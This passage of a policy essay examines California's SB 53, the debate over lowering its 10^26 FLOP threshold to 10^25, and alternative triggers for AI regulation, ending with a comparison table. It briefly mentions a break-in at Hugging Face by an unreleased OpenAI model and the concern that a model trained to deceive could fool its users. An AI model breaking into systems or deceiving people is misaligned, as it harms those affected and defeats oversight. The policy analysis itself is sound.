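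### What California's review recommends

Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws on 18 September 2026, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The state released the results two months later. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline safety standards for AI companies, with mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment.
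- Companies should report more kinds of incident and have verified ways to shut down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of these recommendations would change the 10^26 threshold. The broader incident reporting would address the gap that excluded the Hugging Face break-in. The announcement also says that "all AI companies" should follow the baseline standards. This could extend the standards to models trained with much less compute than the current threshold, but the wording leaves unclear which models a company would have to test. A mandatory audit of a company that makes tenant-screening software would be very different from an audit of OpenAI.

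The California Department of Technology must deliver its separate review of the threshold by 1 January 2027. It must take input from academics, companies, government bodies and the open-source community, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A number like 10^26 or 10^25 fits the statute's emphasis on simple, verifiable definitions better than a test of capability does, even if the number picks out the wrong models. McCandlish's disclosure is a good reason for the department to lower the number, but also a reason to doubt that outsiders can verify it.

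An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made some revisions easier by letting the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. By September, legislators had removed that power and a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, to reduce opposition, according to a later Assembly analysis.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the review's recommendations. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore apply from January 2028, after another year of efficiency gains. The Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53,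 *Trust but Verify* (2026), lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the law for years.

### Whether to lower the line to 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it described the 10^26 FLOP threshold as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended that the rules cover large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish says the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because its efficient models are the ones that fall below the current one.

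David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that it would impose costs on smaller companies and independent developers that rich laboratories could bear more easily. The article puts the training compute of leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs, 100 times the proposed threshold.

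McCandlish's statement four days later undercut that comparison, at least for Anthropic. If a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can advance the frontier, then 10^25 is much closer to the leading models than Sacks's argument assumes. Some other companies may well use 10^27, but a rule based on their compute use will miss companies that need less to build frontier models.

Sacks's point about smaller companies depends on which developers a lower threshold would cover, and Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. If California lowered the threshold to 10^25 and kept its $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties, a startup with $20 million in revenue would still avoid them. But SB 53 applies its lighter duties to every frontier developer regardless of revenue, and a startup could now cross 10^25 for several million dollars. Sacks would therefore have a reasonable complaint about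 a bill that lowered the threshold for everyone. Lowering it only for large developers would mostly add paperwork for companies that can afford it, including reports on many ordinary models that are not the best at anything.

Both sides have money at stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in startups, which benefit from lighter rules. Anthropic already tests its models and publishes the results, so a wider law would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does neither. Hashim and colleagues quote an open statement in which people who otherwise agree on very little accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The proposal would add duties to Anthropic's own models, which counts against that accusation but doesn't refute it, because a company can accept a burden that falls more heavily on its competitors.

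If the United States keeps a compute threshold, 10^25 operations with a revenue test is a better rule than the current one, on the evidence so far. It would cover efficient models that the current threshold misses, and the revenue test would address most of Sacks's objection. The threshold would also need regular revision, which legislators have so far not delegated.

### How far this helps the civil-rights critics

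In July 2024 Hooker predicted that fixed thresholds would soon fail to track capability. Less than two and a half years later, a leading laboratory reported that most of its new models were below the American threshold. This supports her prediction, and it is strong evidence for critics who accept that advanced models are dangerous and dispute only the use of compute to identify them.

The discovery that leading models need less compute than people thought is much less useful to critics whose main concern is discrimination. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is 10% below California's threshold. The face-recognition network described earlier is below it by a factor of ten million, and the Dutch scoring formula by far more, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover only the Claude model. If anything, the discovery will lead legislators to spend more time on leading models.

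The Hugging Face case is more useful to these critics than the compute figures. SB 53 failed there because of its definition of harm, which also excludes discrimination. California's legislators will probably widen that definition in 2027 to include break-ins by AI models. They could add discrimination at the same time, but the duty to report would still fall on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, not on the landlords, police departments and benefits offices that use small systems.

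## Other ways to decide which systems to regulate

Even with a wider definition of harm, legislators would still have to decide which companies and systems must comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts the possible criteria into four groups: facts about the developer, the resources used to build a model (including training compute), the model's measured properties, and its effects once people use it. It advises legislators to start from the purpose of the law. If they want to protect startups, they can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If they fear misuse, they can test models for the abilities a criminal would need, and if they fear large-scale disruption, they can count users.

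The California Report also considers how early a trigger can be measured, how much people agree on the measurement, and whether outsiders can check it. Most alternatives to training compute track danger more closely, but they can only be measured later or they cost more to apply.

### Capability tests

A law could apply to any model shown by a test to have a dangerous ability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. The developer or an outside evaluator would usually run the test once the model was largely trained. The California Report compares this with the American limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories check by testing the product itself. However, AI evaluators have not yet agreed on which tests to trust, as laboratories have on how to measure lead. A model's score also depends on how long it can reason and which tools it has, so a regulator would have to specify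 both.

Thorough outside evaluation is expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate the Hugging Face break-in (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* expected 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. If each needed the same amount, the total would be about $31 million, excluding salaries. Routine tests may well be cheaper than an investigation.

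Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a capability trigger would discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities. A company that suspects its new model could help design a pathogen would avoid regulation by not running the test that might confirm it. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject compute thresholds too, but they concede that nobody has found another property of a model that works better as a trigger.

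Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute as the first filter and capability tests to make up for its weaknesses. If the law required every developer above the compute threshold to test its models, a company couldn't escape further duties by skipping the tests. It could still test badly, for example by giving the model too little time to reason.

### Thresholds that move with the best models

Hooker proposes that regulators examine the riskiest few per cent of each year's models, and Cohere also prefers thresholds that change over time. A simpler rule would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Developers would calculate their compute as they do now, and a regulator would publish the current maximum. This takes little extra work and shows before training whether a model is covered, but it only works if companies disclose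 their largest runs, which many keep secret. Regulating a percentage of models would also require an agreed list of which models to count. Hugging Face hosts more than a million, so even 1 per cent of them would be over 10,000.

If the threshold were a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, a company with enough chips could exempt its competitors' models by training a much larger one. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If that were the largest run, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP and would cover an efficient model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If another company then used 2 × 10^27 FLOP for a single model, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and no longer cover the efficient model, even though that model was no safer than before.

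A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload fairly steady, but a model doesn't become less dangerous because a better one appears. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon this year will still be able to do so after forty others have surpassed it.

The Center for Data Innovation instead wants the definition to change as capabilities change. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to develop the definition in consultation with companies and update it regularly. Such a definition could cover efficient models that a compute ranking misses. However, officials would have to test many models to find out which were the most capable, which would bring back the cost of testing.

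### Several criteria together

Annex XIII to the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission consider a model's compute alongside its test results, its users and other evidence, such as its estimated energy consumption. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model that falls below the numerical threshold. Officials can therefore respond to a surprise without new legislation. However, some of the evidence is available only after release, and a developer can't be sure in advance how officials will weigh it.

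Cohere suggests adding other criteria to compute, and Hooker would combine several measures into an index of risk. An index is more predictable than a judgement by officials, but the weights can change which model ranks as riskier. Suppose model A scores 9 out of 10 for compute and 3 for number of users, while model B scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, B ranks higher, with an average of 6.5 to A's 6. If compute counts double, A ranks higher, with 7 to B's 6. Developers would lobby over the weights, and nobody has enough data on AI disasters to show which weights are right.

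The Commission can't use Annex XIII to designate a benefits formula, because the annex covers only general-purpose models.

### Users and observed harm

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can easily count its users from account records. But the count isn't available until months after release, and it can be misleading because a reseller with a single account can serve thousands of people. If the weights are public, the developer may have no idea how many people use the model.

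The number of users can also differ greatly from the number of people affected. The Dutch tax authority was the only user of a model that selected almost 93,000 applications for checks. The California Report notes this problem and treats the type of use, such as whether an employer relies on the model to choose staff, as part of a model's impact.

A regulator could instead respond to observed harm. The California Report recommends a reporting system like those for aircraft incidents and reactions to vaccines, in which developers would have to report certain events and users could choose to report others. This approach is promising for small systems because reports can reveal harms that legislators did not think to list.

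Handling the reports takes staff, and the California Report cites an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident reporting system will cost billions of dollars over ten years. Even mandatory systems can miss many events, because victims can only report what they know about. The Dutch parents, for example, didn't know that a model had selected them.

### The company instead of the model

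Revenue is easier to measure than any property of a model because accountants already calculate it every year. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that a company with high sales can afford lawyers and auditors, while a startup with an expensive model may not be able to. They write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups that would benefit from being exempt under a revenue threshold.

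Appenzeller and Perault argue persuasively against the main alternative, a threshold based on training cost. Developers increasingly build on one another's models, so nobody can say clearly what a given model cost. For example, DeepSeek made one of its models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on reasoning examples generated by another DeepSeek model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that the research behind those examples cost millions. Including all related research at both companies would bring the total closer to $1 billion. A law with a $100 million cost threshold could cover the model or exempt it, depending on which costs counted.

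How well a revenue threshold works depends on the amount chosen. Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal of $5 million as too low and think a Texas proposal of $100 billion would probably separate startups from large companies. In 2025 the Texas threshold would have covered Google and Microsoft but exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main companies that frontier laws are meant to regulate. California's legislators raised SB 53's threshold from $100 million to $500 million to reduce opposition, according to the California Assembly analysis.

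The California Report warns against ordinary measures of company size, such as the number of employees. These measures can miss a small company with an influential model, such as DeepSeek, and include a large company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer part of this objection by counting only spending on AI research and development. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous year or plans to spend that much this year. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Ball had argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a company is a more stable basis for regulation than a model, because methods of building models change quickly.

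The duties would also apply to the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in internal procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Unlike a threshold for each model's training compute, company-wide rules could cover a developer that fails to protect a valuable algorithm from spies, or one that runs hundreds of small models as a coordinated group.

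A company could try to avoid the rule by recording research as product development, so auditors would need a clear definition of AI research. More seriously, the rule would miss a laboratory that builds an excellent model for less than $1 billion. Legislators could choose a lower figure, as Michigan's HB 4668 does. Its thresholds are $100 million in spending a year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

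### How people use the system

Under a use-based rule, the organisation that adopts a system usually has to work out whether the law applies, sometimes with information from the supplier. It can do so as soon as it knows what the system is for. Each assessment may take little work, but a great many organisations have to make one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that such rules can be more burdensome than rules for developers. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI used in any decision with a material effect on access to a job. Social media algorithms affect who sees a job advertisement, so an employer might have needed an assessment before advertising a job there. They imagine a small business as the employer, although they say the bill exempted small businesses. A larger employer would still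 have had the problem. A bill could limit the problem by, for example, covering only software that affects the choice between applicants.

Organisations can also decide too readily that a law doesn't apply to them. The California Report cites research on an AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied. Many published nothing, and outsiders can't tell whether such a company is exempt or breaking the law. A regulator would need the power to inspect companies that say they are exempt.

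The main weakness for advanced models is that the user may not be able to control the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a model has learned during training to deceive people, its users will generally be unable to detect this and may be among its victims.

### Four cases compared

The table applies each trigger separately to four cases. It assumes that a large company trained the general model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and that the capability tests cover help with weapons and cyberattacks, as frontier laws do.

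| Trigger | Dutch benefits model | Police face recognition | Open voice-cloning model | Capable general model below 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP | No: a laptop could train it | No: about 10^19 FLOP | No: far too small | No: just below the line |
| A tenth of the largest training run | No: far too small | No: far too small | No: far too small | Only while the largest run is below 9 × 10^26 |
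| Capability tests | No: it can only score applications | No: it can only compare faces | No: the tests don't cover impersonation | Yes, if someone tests it properly |
| Annex XIII criteria | No: not general-purpose | No: not general-purpose | Probably not: it does one task | Yes: it also exceeds the EU's 10^25 |
| 10,000 business users | No: one agency used it | Unlikely: its customers are police departments | Unclear: nobody can count the copies | Yes, some time after release |
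| Reports of harm | Yes, but only after families have suffered | Yes, if suspects learn that police used it | Partly: victims rarely know which model it was | Yes, after an incident |
| Revenue above $500 million | No: a public agency built it | Sometimes: suppliers vary greatly in size | Rarely: a small team can release one | Yes, if the developer sells enough |
| $1 billion in general AI research | No: a different kind of work | Usually not: specialised research doesn't count | Only if a large AI company made it | Yes, even before training starts |
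| Use in listed decisions | Yes: it affects access to benefits | Yes, if the list includes policing | No: fraudsters ignore such rules | Only once someone uses it for a listed purpose |

Triggers based on capability or company size mostly correct the failure in the last column. An efficient model from a rich company can fall below a compute threshold, but the company still spends heavily and the model still does well in tests. None of these triggers covers the benefits model, because it was too weak to pass any test of dangerous ability and the agency that built it was not an AI company. Its harm came from the decisions staff made after it flagged an application, and only the use-based trigger depends on those decisions.

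Use-based rules suit the benefits model much better than the general model because the Dutch agency knew from the start what its model was for. A law could have required a check for discrimination before the first family applied. The developer of a general model can't list in advance everything its customers will do with it.

Suppose a company plans a general model in January, trains it from March to July and releases it in September. A rule based on the previous year's research spending already applies in January. A compute rule can apply in February, once the company has booked its chips. Test results arrive around July, and the model might reach 10,000 business users by December. If a benefits office adopts the model two years later, the duties tied to that use begin then. They can still protect claimants, but they begin too late to prevent theft of the weights during training.

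Almost none of these triggers for regulation would cover the voice-cloning model. A capability test could include impersonation, but many small models would be found capable of it, and their developers couldn't recall copies already distributed. Duties on banks and online platforms therefore remain more promising.

### Combining the triggers

Laws can join two triggers with "and" or "or", and this choice matters at least as much as the triggers. SB 53 uses "and" for most of its requirements, which apply only above both its compute and revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This spares small companies, but it can't cover a model below the compute threshold. The EU uses "or", so a model can enter the systemic-risk class through its compute or a decision by the Commission. Legislators who wanted to cover efficient models without burdening startups could require developers to comply if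 they either train a model above 10^25 FLOP and have high revenue, or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider using a model's properties to decide which companies are covered, then applying the duties to all of those companies' risky activities. SB 53 already does some of this by requiring a company-wide safety framework. Extending its transparency reports to all of a covered company's leading models would include one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, as long as the company had also trained a model above the threshold.

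All of these designs need updating. The California Report recommends letting regulators replace the measure as well as the threshold number. Legislators may worry that an agency with this power would extend a law on catastrophic risk to everyday chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that the law limit what updates can cover, for example to the most advanced models in some field or to models that substantially increase a named risk. They would also let an agency exempt a model from some requirements if months of use showed that it hadn't added to the risk. The limits on updates would also stop an agency from using a frontier law to regulate tenant-screening software, so civil-rights advocates would still need separate legislation.

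Many people on both sides accept parts of this arrangement. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a filter but want rules on bias to depend mainly on use. Cohere criticises fixed compute thresholds but is open to keeping compute and adding other measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject compute thresholds and say that their proposal doesn't settle how to regulate face recognition or software that processes insurance claims.

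### Burden, timing and enforcement

Opponents of compute thresholds disagree about which rules cost the most. Appenzeller and Perault want governments to regulate the use of AI because rules on development burden startups that build models. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply, in effect, that use-based rules burden far more organisations. In a hypothetical case, ten laboratories spending $5 million each on compliance would spend $50 million in total, while 100,000 employers spending $5,000 each would spend $500 million. The larger amount could still be worth spending, because the rules for laboratories would not help job applicants.

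They also disagree about when regulation should start. A revenue test applies only after a company has succeeded in the market, which suits investors but could leave a dangerous unreleased model unregulated. Ball and Ramakrishnan want oversight earlier, partly because the government needs to learn about risks before it can decide what to do about them. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved a model that OpenAI had not released, strengthens their argument.

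Enforcement may be the hardest problem, whichever trigger legislators choose. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* argues that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, and officials will need enough expertise to check the evidence that companies disclose under SB 53.

California's SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to assess AI, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Governor Newsom says he has told state agencies to speed up work on both laws. The target for certifying the first verifiers is 2028, according to Stan. If the legislature passes a testing requirement in 2027 that takes effect in January 2028, companies may have to hire certified testers before enough are available.

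Someone also has to pay the testers. According to Stan, OpenAI paid for the tokens that METR used to investigate OpenAI's models. That doesn't show that METR was lenient, but a state that wants independent results could charge every large developer a fee and choose the evaluator itself. Both California laws cover AI systems as well as models, so the same auditors could in principle examine a tenant-screening score if another law required its supplier to submit to an audit.
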